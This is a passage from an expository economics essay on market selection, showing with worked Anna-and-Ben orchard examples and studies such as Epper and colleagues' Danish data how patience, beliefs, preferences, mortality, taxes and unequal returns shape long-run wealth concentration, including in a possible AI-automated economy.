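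Having no regret in the computer scientists' sense, which means that average regret per period tends to zero, isn't enough to survive against a Bayesian investor. Even an investor who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the best portfolio in hindsight takes advantage of luck. But that investor's expected regret stays below a fixed limit, and so does that of a Bayesian who starts with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. The standard regret bound for good no-regret algorithms grows with the logarithm of time, and an algorithm whose regret grows that fast vanishes when it competes with the Bayesian.

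The result reverses if the Bayesian's list of hypotheses leaves out the truth. The Bayesian's regret then grows in proportion to time, and any no-regret algorithm eventually takes over the market. The time this takes depends on the size of the error and on the rival. If the best hypothesis on the list is wrong by one percentage point, then by the formula of Easley and colleagues, the Bayesian falls behind a rival with perfect information after roughly 10,000 periods. Falling behind an algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of time would take about 25 million periods.

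A Bayesian can also fail even when the truth is on the list. Easley and colleagues consider one who gives each new observation slightly too much or too little weight, with equal probability. These errors average to zero, but they keep the Bayesian's beliefs from settling, and regret again grows in proportion to time.

The paper proposes two ways to make Bayesian learning more robust. The first adds a small amount to the weight of every hypothesis after each update, so that none becomes too unlikely to recover if the true probabilities change. This amount shrinks quickly enough that, with high probability, regret stays bounded if the true probabilities never change. The second runs a no-regret algorithm in the background and switches to it permanently if the Bayesian strategy falls too far behind.

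With logarithmic utility, a difference in patience adds t ln(β₁/β₂) to the right-hand side of the wealth formula. This term eventually outweighs any regret that grows more slowly than t. If Anna used an algorithm whose regret was the square root of the number of years, and Ben knew the true probabilities, she would overtake him after roughly 2,300 years. She could learn less well than the best Bayesian and still overtake him, as long as her mistakes kept getting smaller on average.

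### Influence on bond prices after a trader vanishes

In the orchard, prices converge to the survivor's beliefs because the total harvest is the same every year. If total consumption varies, someone whose share of it tends to zero can still affect prices. Leonid Kogan and three co-authors showed in 2006 that this can happen if the person consumes mostly in rare periods when everyone is poor, because an extra unit of consumption is worth most then.

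Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, examines how this affects bonds that pay a fixed amount at a distant date. His model has two investors with the same discount rate and curvature. One forecasts the growth of total consumption correctly. The other, whom he calls the dogmatist, is too optimistic or too pessimistic by an amount that changes over time on a fixed schedule.

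Majumdar adds up the dogmatist's mistakes in two ways. *Total disagreement* is the sum of the squared errors, so it never falls. *Net disagreement* adds the errors with their signs, so optimism at one time can cancel pessimism at another. The dogmatist's share of consumption tends to zero if and only if total disagreement grows without limit, but her influence on the price of a distant bond depends on net disagreement.

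If her pessimism accumulates without limit, her beliefs determine how the market values very distant payments, even as her share of consumption tends to zero. A pessimist expects hard times, when a fixed payment would be especially valuable, so she will pay more for a bond. If she is persistently optimistic, her influence on distant bonds disappears. If she alternates between the two in a regular cycle, her influence keeps rising and falling as the bond's maturity increases, but the yield still approaches a fixed value.

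The effects in Majumdar's main numerical example are small. The dogmatist starts with 5% of consumption and a growth forecast that is about 3.4 percentage points too low, an error that fades over time. Her weight in the price is 5.8% for a 10-year bond and 6.7% for a 30-year bond. She raises the price of the 30-year bond by 1.8%, which lowers its yield by only 0.06 percentage points. By the paper's formulas, her weight reaches one half only for a bond that matures in about 2,000 years. Her share of consumption also falls slowly, because her error fades. After 2,000 years, she would still have an even chance of holding more than 4% of total consumption.

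## What keeps less patient parties in the market

A less patient party loses nearly everything only under several assumptions: people can trade claims on every outcome, their discount factors never change, they or their families last forever, and nobody taxes or restricts their trades. Growth combined with differences in the curvature of utility can reverse the result, and Becker's borrowing limit leaves an impatient household its wages. Dropping the other assumptions can also keep less patient people in the market, and sometimes it lets a trader with mistaken beliefs take over.

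### When some bets are impossible

With complete markets, a trader with wrong beliefs loses wealth because better-informed traders bet against them. If those bets are impossible, wrong beliefs can even help the trader by making them save more.

Blume and Easley give an example with two traders who buy the same asset from a third. The asset doubles their money every period. One buyer knows this, but the other is certain that it will triple their money, and never learns otherwise. The two buyers start with equal wealth and have the same discount factor (0.354) and curvature (0.5).

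With that curvature, a buyer saves a fraction of wealth equal to β² times the return they expect. Since β² is 1/8, the accurate buyer saves 2/8, or 25%, and the optimist saves 3/8, or 37.5%. Both then earn the true return of 2. The accurate buyer's wealth halves every period, while the optimist's falls by only a quarter. The optimist therefore gains on the accurate buyer by a factor of 1.5 each period, and the accurate buyer's share of their joint wealth in period t is

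1 ÷ (1 + 1.5^(t−1))

This is 50% in the first period, 16% in the fifth and 2.5% in the tenth.

The optimist could even be less patient. At the same returns, an optimist with a discount factor of 0.30 would save 27%, which is still more than 25%.

The accurate buyer can't profit from the optimist's mistake, because the only thing on sale is the asset itself. If there were also a claim that paid only when the asset tripled, the optimist would pay for something worthless and soon be poor. (In this exact example, two buyers who are each certain of different things would want to make unlimited bets, so no equilibrium would exist. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper has a version in which neither buyer is certain, and there the optimist vanishes once markets are complete.)

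The outcome also depends on the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility, people save the same fraction whatever return they expect, so the two buyers' shares would stay equal. With curvature above 1, expecting a high return makes people save less. The accurate buyer would then outlast the optimist but lose to a pessimist.

In a model by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, people can trade only money and one risky asset. According to Blume and Easley, a trader in this model who has correct beliefs and is also quite patient can lose everything.

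Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that such failures extend beyond a few odd examples. Their method works for Anna and Ben. Suppose each owns half of an orchard, and each half yields 80 crates in a bad year and 120 in a good one. Good and bad years are equally likely, and the two halves always yield the same amount. Anna and Ben have logarithmic utility and can trade only a loan with a fixed repayment.

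If Ben knew the true odds, he would borrow from Anna. But suppose he thinks a bad year has a probability of 0.553. He then expects to need next year's fruit more than he really will, which exactly offsets his impatience:

0.95 × (0.553/80 + 0.447/120) = 0.97 × (0.5/80 + 0.5/120)

The left side is what an extra crate next year is worth to Ben, and the right side is what it is worth to Anna. Since the two are equal, there is no interest rate at which one of them wants to lend and the other to borrow. Each therefore eats their own fruit forever, and Ben keeps half of the harvest even though he is less patient than Anna and wrong about the weather.

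His mistake keeps him from borrowing. If he could bet on the harvest, it would also lead him to buy fruit for bad years at prices that Anna thinks too high, and his consumption would tend to zero because his survival index is below hers.

Coury and Sciubba prove that this construction is possible for almost any pair of identical traders if there are always fewer assets than possible outcomes. They change one trader's discount factor slightly and find beliefs under which that trader does not want to trade.

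They also prove that survival is weak evidence of accurate beliefs. Suppose there are three possible harvests, of 80, 100 and 120 crates, and people can again trade only a loan. One person thinks all three are equally likely. Another thinks their chances are 26, 5 and 29 in 60, which makes average harvests rare. Both put the same value on a fixed repayment next year, so they accept the same loans, and trading at these prices never makes the second person poorer for being wrong. With complete markets, there would be a separate price for fruit after each kind of harvest, and the two people would disagree about all three.

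### Preferences that separate risk from timing

In the standard formula, a single number, γ, measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Economists who study asset prices often use *recursive preferences*, which give each attitude its own number. γ then measures only risk aversion, while the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, ψ, measures how readily people put off consumption when they expect a higher return. In the standard formula, ψ is always 1/γ.

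In *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, Borovička (2013) studies two traders in complete markets who have identical recursive preferences but different beliefs about growth. Under standard preferences, the trader with less accurate beliefs vanishes. Under recursive preferences, four outcomes are possible: the more accurate trader dominates, the less accurate trader dominates, both survive, or chance determines which one dominates.

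The reason is easiest to see when total consumption is constant and the traders bet on some outside event. Suppose one trader has correct beliefs and owns nearly everything, while another has wrong beliefs and owns almost nothing. Prices then match the correct beliefs, so the small trader mistakes fairly priced bets for bargains. This affects the small trader's wealth in two ways.

1. The bets bring no extra return on average, but the swings they cause slow the typical growth of wealth, by e²/2γ² a year. Here e is the error in the trader's yearly forecast, measured in standard deviations.
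2. The trader expects a high return and, if ψ is above 1, saves more. This raises the growth of wealth by (ψ − 1)e²/2γ a year.

The second effect is larger if

ψ > 1 + 1/γ

For example, with γ = 5 and ψ = 1.5, a small trader with an error of 0.1 loses 0.02% a year to bad bets and gains 0.05% a year through saving. Both figures grow with the square of the error, so the gain stays larger than the loss and the trader survives however large the error is. In the standard case ψ is 1/γ, which is always less than 1 + 1/γ, so the saving effect is never strong enough.

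If the small trader grows rich, prices move toward their beliefs and the apparent bargains disappear. A trader who owns nearly everything also has nobody left to bet with on a large scale, and must hold roughly what the whole market holds. The accurate trader is then the small one and sees assets at the wrong prices. Both can survive because prices always shift in favor of whoever has less wealth.

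When total consumption is risky, optimists have a further advantage because they hold more of the risky assets that pay a higher return. The table applies Borovička's formulas to two traders, one who estimates yearly growth correctly and one who overestimates it by 0.2 percentage points. The volatility of growth is 2% a year and ψ is 1.5.

| Risk aversion | In the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | One trader takes over, and chance decides which |
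| 0.4 to 1.2 | The accurate trader dominates |
| 1.2 to 4.5 | Both survive |
| Above 4.5 | The optimist dominates |

When risk aversion is very low, a trader who has lost a lot keeps making large bets and usually loses the rest. When it is high, both traders bet little, so the optimist's mistakes cost less. The reward for holding risky assets is also larger.

Borovička's traders are equally patient, so these results are about beliefs. We can extend the calculation for constant total consumption to a small trader who is also less patient. Impatience slows the growth of that trader's wealth by ψ times the gap in discount rates. With γ = 5 and ψ = 1.5, Ben could survive against Anna only if his yearly forecasts were off by about one standard deviation. If the gap in their discount rates were 0.1 percentage points instead of 2.08, an error of about 0.22 standard deviations would be enough. It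 therefore looks plausible that forecast errors could keep a slightly less patient trader in the market, but far-fetched that they could do so for Ben.

*Survival in speculative markets* (Dindo, 2019) describes the general pattern with "effective" discount factors, which depend on how people actually spread their consumption over time. Survival depends on a person's effective discount factor and similarly adjusted beliefs, and prices can make both differ from the discount factor and beliefs in that person's preferences.

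Some departures from the standard formula have smaller effects. Blume and Easley discuss a 2008 paper by Scott Condie about traders who dislike not knowing the odds and judge each portfolio by the worst probabilities they consider possible. If total consumption is constant, these traders can survive beside someone with correct beliefs, but only by refusing to bet, so they don't affect prices. They vanish from the market if total consumption is risky and the true probabilities lie well inside the range they consider.

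### Patience that falls as consumption rises

Borovička's small trader saves more because of prices, while in an older theory the small trader saves more because patience depends on consumption. If people become less patient as they consume more, Anna's patience falls as she gains fruit and Ben's rises as he loses it, until they are equally patient.

Stokey and Lucas (1984), in *Optimal growth with many consumers*, built a theory of efficient plans on this assumption, which they called increasing marginal impatience. Suppose that Anna's discount rate is 3.05% when she eats 50 crates a year, Ben's is 5.13%, and each person's rate rises by 0.04 percentage points for every extra crate. The steady state is where

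3.05 + 0.04x = 5.13 − 0.04x

and x is the number of crates that Anna has gained from Ben. The solution is x = 26. Anna ends up with 76 crates and Ben with 24, and both have a discount rate of 4.09%.

Anna still gets the larger share, because she is more patient than Ben at any given level of consumption. But the starting weights no longer affect the long-run shares, which are 76 for Anna and 24 for Ben whether she starts with 1% of the weight or 99%. When two people had the same fixed discount factor, their starting weights determined their shares forever.

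Ben stays in the market only if this effect is strong enough. If each person's rate rose by less than about 0.021 percentage points per crate, Anna would still be more patient than Ben when she had all 100 crates, and his consumption would tend to zero as before.

Stokey and Lucas proved that such plans converge when two people share a single good that can't be stored, as in the orchard. Epstein (1987), in *A Simple Dynamic General Equilibrium Model*, extended the result to any number of people in an economy with capital. The economy has one steady state and returns to it from any starting point close enough (apart from some rare cases in the market version). Epstein also found that this stability requires impatience to rise with consumption for all but at most one person.

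Suppose instead that both discount rates fall by 0.04 percentage points for every extra crate. Anna and Ben are then equally patient when she has 24 crates and he has 76, but this division is unstable. If Ben gets slightly more than 76 crates, he becomes more patient than Anna and his share keeps growing. If he gets slightly fewer, Anna becomes more patient and her share keeps growing instead. The starting weights can therefore determine who takes over as well as when.

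Much therefore depends on whether people become more or less patient as they grow richer. Epstein acknowledges that economists often suppose they become more patient, but he offers three arguments that they become less patient. The first is that models behave badly without this assumption, though that is more a reason to want it to be true than evidence for it. The second is that someone who expects plenty in the future has more reason to favor the present. The third is that impatience rises with consumption if people prefer not to have their good years, or their bad ones, bunched together. Epstein leaves it to others to test the assumption against the facts.

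### Death and new arrivals

In the original orchard, Anna's share of the harvest takes about 105 years to reach 90%. If she dies before then and her wealth doesn't pass to someone equally patient, the process starts again.

Gârleanu and Panageas (2007), in *Young, Old, Conservative, and Bold*, keep several types of people in the market by having newcomers replace those who die. Everyone faces the same constant risk of death, and all newcomers have the same earning prospects whatever their type. People leave no bequests. An insurance company pays them a yearly income while they live and takes their financial wealth when they die. The types differ in their attitudes to risk and timing, and one type's wealth typically grows faster, but no individual lives long enough for that type to own everything.

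The same reasoning applies to patience. Suppose an orchard supports many people, who each receive an equal share of the harvest every year they are alive. Half of all newcomers are as patient as Anna, and the other half are as patient as Ben. All have logarithmic utility, and they borrow and lend freely, with the kind of insurance Gârleanu and Panageas describe. The table shows how much of the harvest the patient half consumes in the long run.

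| Average lifetime | Share of the patient half |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 56% |
| 50 years | 64% |
| 200 years | 84% |
| No death | Tends to 100% |

With an average lifetime of 50 years, the interest rate settles at 3.64%, between the two discount rates. Each patient person's consumption rises by 0.6% a year, and each impatient person's falls by 1.5% a year. The same forces operate as before, but only within a lifetime.

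Inheritance can keep less patient people in the market if heirs differ in patience from their parents. If heirs are always exactly as patient as their parents, each family is in effect one immortal person, and the most patient family still comes to dominate. Andolfatto and Redekop consider the case in which some people die each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is random. More patient people are then richer on average, but they don't own everything, because a patient person's fortune eventually passes to an heir who spends it.

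Stefanski and Trew (2019) cite evidence that children's preferences strongly resemble their parents' and that patient people have more children. If so, new generations may speed up the shift toward patience, because patient families will make up a growing share of the population.

New households can also arrive without anyone dying. In Bouché and Pakhnin's model they do, and existing households don't take the newcomers' interests into account. If utility has the standard form and capital and labor are substitutes in production, there is exactly one long-run equilibrium. In it, either the most patient households own all the capital, as Ramsey conjectured, or some less patient households own capital too.

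Even very patient newcomers start with nothing and need time to save, so capital per person stays scarcer than in a fixed population. This keeps the interest rate above the lowest discount rate. A less patient household can then hold wealth if its own discount rate is also below the interest rate.

We can calculate how much population growth this takes in Anna and Ben's grain economy, where a third of output goes to the owners of capital. Suppose half of the new households are like Anna and half like Ben, and nobody can borrow. If only the households like Anna own capital, the interest rate is

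Anna's discount rate + half the population growth rate

With growth of 1% a year, that is 3.55%, which is too low for households like Ben to save. They would own capital only if the population grew by more than about 4.2% a year. If their discount rate were 3.5%, they would need growth of only about 0.9%. New arrivals therefore help households that are nearly as patient as the most patient ones but do little for Ben.

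### Taxes on capital

Governments can also change who owns capital. Bouché and Pakhnin find that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can each lead less patient households to own capital. Each policy tends to raise the return that savers receive, which makes saving worthwhile for these households. Public debt absorbs savings that would otherwise have become capital, a wage tax leaves new households less to save, and a subsidy adds to the return directly.

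A flat tax on income from capital doesn't spread ownership in Becker's setting, where the population is fixed and nobody can borrow. Suppose the government takes 30% of this income in the grain economy and divides the revenue equally between Anna and Ben. Anna saves until her return after tax is 3.09%, as before, and at that return Ben still doesn't want to save. So Anna still owns all the capital, but there is less of it than there would be without the tax.

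A progressive tax can spread ownership more evenly because it gives Anna and Ben different after-tax returns. Suppose the tax rate on income from a household's last unit of capital rises by 0.1 percentage points with each unit it owns, so a household with 400 units pays 40% on the income from the 400th. In the steady state, the after-tax return on the last unit must be 3.09% for Anna and 5.26% for Ben. This happens when the pre-tax interest rate is 5.66%, with Anna paying 45% on the income from her last unit and Ben paying 7%. The table compares the three steady states, again with the revenue divided equally.

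| | No tax | Flat 30% tax | Progressive tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's capital | 1,293 | 757 | 453 |
| Ben's capital | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Output | 120 | 100 | 89 |
| Anna's consumption | 80 | 62 | 52 |
| Ben's consumption | 40 | 38.5 | 36 |

The progressive tax gives Ben some capital and raises his share of consumption from 33% to 41%. But he consumes less than he would without any tax, because having less capital to work with lowers his wage from 40 to 30. Even if he received all the tax revenue, he would consume only 39.

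These figures describe the long run. While the economy runs down its capital, people can consume more than it produces, and Ben would value this early consumption more than Anna would. The long-run loss is so large partly because Anna's saving in this model is extremely sensitive to taxes. Her discount rate is fixed, so she reduces her capital until her after-tax return is back where it was. If she became less patient as she grew richer, a tax that made her poorer would make her more willing to save, and capital would fall less.

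The tax does not raise Ben's consumption here. It may still be worthwhile to people who worry about concentrated ownership, for example because they fear that a single owner would have too much political power.

The orchard has no capital to lose, so slowing the shift does much less harm there. If a rule or a tax kept Anna and Ben at 50 crates each forever, the harvest would stay the same, and Ben's heirs would keep half of it. Anna and Ben would lose only their gains from trade, which each of them values at less than a 4% increase in fruit every year.

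### Limits on betting

Another argument for restricting trade applies when people trade because they disagree about facts. Suppose the two equally patient traders from before, who put a coin's chance of heads at 0.6 and 0.4, each have 50 crates of fruit. They bet so that the winner ends up with 60 crates and the loser with 40. Given their own beliefs, each expects the bet to benefit them as much as having 2% more fruit would.

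They can't both be right about the coin. The loser's utility falls by more than the winner's rises, so their average utility falls by as much as if both had lost 2% of their fruit. This is true whatever the real probability of heads is, even though the bet is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs.

In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Lawrence Blume, Timothy Cogley, David Easley, Thomas Sargent and Viktor Tsyrennikov propose a way to rank market structures when people's beliefs differ. They describe circumstances in which markets with restrictions such as borrowing limits or trading costs rank above complete markets.

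The main drawback of such limits is lost insurance, because people use the same claims to bet and to protect themselves. Suppose the coin also decides whose trees do well, so that without trade one person would harvest 60 crates and the other 40. Closing the market would then harm them as much in a single year as the bet did, but it would still prevent the losses that build up when one person's winnings become the stake for the next bet. A restriction makes the most sense where people disagree a lot and have little to insure.

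This argument doesn't carry over to patience. Ben prefers fruit now, and no discovery about the world would show that he or Anna had made a mistake. Both gain from his borrowing, judged by their own preferences at the start, whoever turns out to be right about the weather. A case for stopping him has to rest on the interests of other people, such as the heirs who will repay his debts, or on giving Ben's later years more weight than he does.

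## What wealth data say about the size and speed of the effect

No country's wealth belongs entirely to its most patient people. In Denmark, the richest tenth own between 50% and 80% of all wealth, depending on the definition, and Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, report that inequality there stayed reasonably stable over 35 years. This is consistent with the theory, because 35 years is a short time for differences in patience to change the distribution of wealth. Danish data link patience with wealth, but the link is much weaker than the long-run results might suggest.

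### How fast markets punish mistakes

Yan calibrated a model in which some investors misjudge the average growth rate of the economy. If everyone has the same preferences, these investors eventually lose out, but Yan calls the process "excessively slow".

Suppose that yearly growth varies by about 2 percentage points around its average, and an optimist overestimates the average by 0.2 points. With logarithmic utility, the optimist's wealth then falls by about 0.5% a year relative to that of an equally patient investor who has the average right. If they start with equal wealth, the optimist typically holds 38% of their joint wealth after a century and 10% after about 440 years. Because of luck, the optimist still has a 31% chance of being the richer of the two after a century.

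A discount rate 0.5 percentage points lower would cancel the optimist's losses. Yan therefore finds that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs come to dominate the market.

Investors lose far more from their mistakes when they can make many of them at once. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013, *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*) calibrate a model in which an investor who misjudges the expected returns of many assets by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years.

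That is a loss of about 12% a year. If one mistake costs 0.5% a year, as in the example above, 24 independent mistakes of the same size cost 12%. To make up for this through patience, the investor would need a discount rate 12 percentage points below everyone else's. If the others had Ben's rate of 5.13%, the investor's rate would have to be negative.

More frequent trading also makes investors with mistaken beliefs fall behind sooner. In Easley and colleagues' example, a slightly mistaken investor falls behind after about 10,000 periods, which is 40 years with 250 trading days a year but 10,000 years if people trade once a year. To last a hundred times as many periods, the investor would need a hypothesis ten times as accurate. More assets and more frequent trading don't speed up the effect of patience.

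### Measured patience and Danish wealth

To test whether patient people are richer, researchers need a measure of patience that isn't based on wealth. Epper and colleagues measured patience in an online experiment with real money, then linked the results to Danish government records.

The researchers invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen at the age of seven. In February 2015, 3,620 of them (13%) completed the experiment. Each participant made 15 choices about when to receive money. In a typical choice, they had ten blocks of 100 points, with each block worth 25 kroner (about $4), and decided how many to take in 8 weeks and how many to leave until 16 weeks. Each block they left grew to 105 points. In other choices the return was higher, up to 25% for the same eight-week wait.

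The patience score is the fraction of blocks that a person left until week 16, averaged over five such choices. About 19% of participants left every block every time, so the experiment couldn't measure differences in patience among them. A random draw decided which choice counted, and participants received 245 kroner on average.

Banks, employers and pension companies report most of the wealth and income data to the Danish tax authorities, so the results don't depend on what people remember or admit to. Epper and colleagues ranked each participant's wealth among people born in the same year and compared the most patient third with the least patient third.

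| Comparison of top and bottom thirds | Gap in average wealth rank |
|---|---|
| By patience | 6–7 percentiles |
| By years of education | 7–8 percentiles |
| By parents' wealth | 15 percentiles |
| If patience alone determined wealth rank | 67 percentiles |

The last row shows the average ranks if wealth followed patience exactly. The most patient third would fill the top third of the ranking and average 83, while the least patient third would average 17. The actual gap is about a tenth of that 66-point gap. It persisted from 2001 to 2015, so brief good or bad luck around the time of the experiment can't explain it.

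The most patient participants had on average 215,000 kroner (about $33,000) more wealth than the least patient, a gap of roughly half the median wealth. The link between patience and wealth is close to zero among the poorest, but at the 95th percentile of wealth it is about three times as strong as on average.

Epper and colleagues found that the link between patience and wealth was no longer significant among people with few liquid assets relative to their income. Limits on borrowing help to explain why. The finding fits Becker's model, in which all the less patient households end up at the same borrowing limit.

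### How large a difference in patience this implies

Epper and colleagues also estimated average discount rates of 39% to 51% a year from the choices. Nobody with such a rate would save for retirement at ordinary interest rates. People probably treat a small payment in an experiment separately from the rest of their finances, so the experiment is better at ranking people by patience than at measuring their discount rates. We therefore can't simply put these estimated discount rates into a formula for how long dominance takes.

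We can also get a rough figure from the wealth gap. Suppose Anna and Ben each earn the same income every year for 60 adult years, can borrow and save at 4%, have logarithmic utility and leave nothing to heirs. In the savings model that Epper and colleagues use, after 20 years Anna has saved 3.1 years' income and Ben owes 3.4 years' income, a gap of 6.5 years' income.

The Danish gap is much smaller, a little over half of the participants' median yearly income. In this model, a difference in discount rates of about 0.18 percentage points would produce it. If two parties who differed by that much began with equal shares of an orchard's fruit, the more patient one would take about 1,200 years to reach a 90% share.

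This figure is probably too low, because errors in measuring patience and limits on credit both shrink the observed gap. Few banks, for example, would lend Ben 3.4 years' income. But even if the true gap were five times as large, the patient party would take more than two centuries to reach 90%.

### What the correlation cannot show

Researchers can't assign patience to people at random, so patient people may be richer for reasons other than saving. They may stay in school longer, have richer parents or choose better-paid work. Epper and colleagues added 70 control variables, including education, school grades, income, parents' wealth and attitudes to risk, and about three-quarters of the link between patience and wealth remained.

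The missing quarter is hard to interpret. If patience leads people to study and study makes them richer, controlling for education removes part of patience's own effect. *Time preferences and their life outcome correlates* describes this problem in a Hungarian survey. Patient people had more wealth, and the link remained after controlling for attitudes to risk, age, gender and ethnicity, but it lost statistical significance once the controls included education and work. The paper calls education and work "probably bad controls" because they affect wealth directly. The remaining three-quarters in Denmark could equally include the effect of something unmeasured.

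Wealth might also make people patient. Someone with money in the bank can easily wait eight weeks for a bonus. To test this, Epper and colleagues used an older survey of 2,548 people born between 1952 and 1955, who had answered a crude question about patience at ages 18 to 21. Their answers were related to their wealth some 30 years later. A windfall in middle age couldn't explain that relationship, but having grown up in a rich family still could.

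Results can also change with the method. In *Discount rate heterogeneity among older households*, Bozio, Laroque and O'Dea (2016) used older households' income and changes in wealth to calculate their consumption, then inferred discount rates from how consumption changed over time. For example, with logarithmic utility and an interest rate of 3%, a household whose consumption falls by 1% a year has a discount rate of 4%. The average rate was much lower than in experiments. Bozio and colleagues were surprised to find that less educated households were more patient, whereas experiments with younger people usually show the opposite.

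That method depends on curvature as well. If the household in the example had a curvature of 2, the same fall in consumption would imply a discount rate of 5%. A household may also cut its spending because of age or illness rather than impatience.

A perfect measure of patience wouldn't be enough to predict who ends up with everything. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2011) adds people who judge their consumption against a standard of living that rises with the economy. Like Yan, Muraviev finds a single survivor in the long run. If the economy is growing and curvature is above 1, a stronger attachment to this standard helps a person survive, because it makes them more willing to wait for larger consumption later.

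Suppose Anna and Ben both have a curvature of 3, the economy grows by 2% a year and Anna ignores the standard of living. Leaving risk aside, Ben outlasts her if he adjusts for a little more than half of any rise in the standard of living, so someone who surveyed only their patience would wrongly expect Anna to outlast him.

### Small differences and unequal wealth

Economists have also asked what differences in patience would produce the inequality we see. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith did this in an influential 1998 model of the whole economy, and others have followed. According to a summary by Epper and colleagues, even limited differences in discount factors can make wealth much more unequal than in a model where everyone is equally patient, and bring the models much closer to the actual distribution of wealth.

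A small difference in patience can matter this much because wealth is what remains after people consume part of their income. Suppose two families with logarithmic utility earn the same constant wage forever, start with no wealth, and can borrow or save at 4%. One has a discount rate of 3.9% and the other 4.1%. After a century, the more patient family consumes only about 16% more than the other, but it has wealth equal to 2.6 years' wages, while the other has debt equal to 2.4 years' wages.

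A good fit is only modest evidence that patience is the cause. If economists choose discount factors so that a model matches the distribution of wealth, the match can't also confirm those discount factors. Differences in earnings, inheritances or investment returns could produce a similar distribution. The Danish study is valuable because it measured patience separately.

Even if patience matters, several things can stop the most patient from owning everything. A family's patience changes from one generation to the next. Suppose half of all owners are like Anna and half like Ben, and each spends a fraction of wealth equal to their discount rate. A new heir takes over about every 30 years and is equally likely to be of either type. In the long run, the patient half of owners then hold about 64% of wealth. If the two discount rates differ by only 0.18 percentage points, they hold 51%. Taxes,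 wars and bad luck also break up fortunes.

Wages limit how much people who own no capital lose as wealth concentrates. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that owners of capital in developed countries have historically received 20% to 40% of national income. So even if one family had owned all the capital, most income would have gone to workers.

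### If machines can replace workers

Trammell and Patel argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which claimed that inequality tends to keep rising because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this claim was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

In the past, capital depended on workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated more capital, the return on each unit fell and each worker became more valuable. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this view, at least for the United States. This is also why Ben's wage rose in the grain economy even as he lost all his capital.

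If robots can do all the work, another robot is useful even when there are no more people to operate it. Output can then grow in proportion to capital, and saving no longer lowers the interest rate. Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, though wages may still be high in absolute terms.

Suppose Anna and Ben each own half the capital in such an economy, the interest rate stays at 10% and both have logarithmic utility. Anna's wealth grows by about 7% a year and Ben's by about 4.9%. After a century, Anna has 89% of the capital, though Ben is about 130 times as rich as he was at the start. Ben's share of consumption falls toward zero because, unlike in the grain economy, he has no wage to support it.

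Young people and poor countries have been able to catch up partly by saving from their wages. Trammell and Patel expect this catching up to slow or stop once labour is no longer scarce. Inheritance would then matter much more, and a family that spent its fortune could hardly ever recover it.

The argument requires machines to be close substitutes for nearly all human work. If some important tasks still need people, wages could rise instead. Natural resources could also limit growth. Their owners now receive about 5% of global income, but Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the planet. The economy would then be more like the orchard, whose harvest nobody can increase by saving.

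### Patience and higher returns

Trammell and Patel argue that fortunes would keep diverging in an automated economy because some people save more and some earn higher returns. Only the first reason is about patience. The standard models leave out the second by assuming that everyone can buy the same assets at the same prices.

With logarithmic utility, wealth in the example grows at the rate of return minus the owner's discount rate. If Ben earned 13% a year while Anna earned 10%, his wealth would grow by about 7.9% a year and hers by about 7%. He would slowly pull ahead despite being less patient.

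The rich may earn higher returns because some investments have fixed costs or are open only to large investors. Trammell and Patel note that privately held firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Many AI companies have stayed private during their fastest growth, so ordinary savers couldn't buy shares in them. But AI might help small investors by making such companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Trammell and Patel don't expect the gap in returns to close completely.

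Patience wouldn't concentrate wealth any faster in an automated economy, however high the interest rate, but gaps in returns could widen. Suppose the rich always earn returns a fifth higher than everyone else's. Their advantage is one percentage point at an interest rate of 5%, but ten points at 50%. Someone with a ten-point advantage would go from half of all wealth to 90% in 22 years, while Anna needs 105 years to do this through patience alone. If wealth becomes extremely concentrated quickly, unequal returns are therefore a more likely cause than unequal patience.

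The link that Epper and colleagues found remained strong after they controlled for people's past investment returns and the interest rates they faced when borrowing, so it doesn't seem to come from differences in returns.

### Saving for its own sake

Trammell and Patel list people who are most patient or who "act that way by saving a lot" among those who would "inherit the earth". The motive for saving doesn't affect how fast wealth grows. If someone reinvests everything, perhaps because they like owning things, their wealth grows by about 3% a year relative to Anna's. Starting with 1% of the capital, they would own as much as she does after about 151 years.

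A human heir might eventually spend the fortune, but Trammell and Patel think more families will use trusts to prevent this. They also think AI systems may find it much easier to commit to a policy. A foundation can save for centuries too, although US law generally requires it to spend at least 5% of its assets each year. They argue that this requirement would matter little if interest rates were many times higher.

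Whether that is right depends on how much everyone else spends. With logarithmic utility, Anna spends about 3% of her wealth a year at any interest rate, so a foundation that spends 5% would still fall behind her. But if her utility had a curvature of 2 and the interest rate were 50%, she would spend about 27% a year, and the foundation would quickly outgrow her.

In the orchard, the dominant party ate nearly all the fruit. Here, an owner who never spends anything could own almost everything while Anna and Ben still did all the consuming. The owner would gain only the power or satisfaction of ownership.

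A reply posted under the essay objects that AIs, rather than the heirs of today's rich, might end up owning most capital, because new forms of capital could appear so quickly that AI systems understood them far better than people did. The reply also criticises the essay for treating preferences as fixed when culture shapes them. That is a serious problem for predictions about patience in particular, because a small difference in patience has to last for centuries to have much effect.

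### Taxing capital when labour is no longer scarce

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. In the example with Anna and Ben, if the interest rate is 10%, a 21% tax on her capital income and none on his would make their wealth grow equally fast. This ignores how the government uses the revenue. If Anna were also richer than Ben and earned 15% because of her wealth, the tax rate would have to be 47%.

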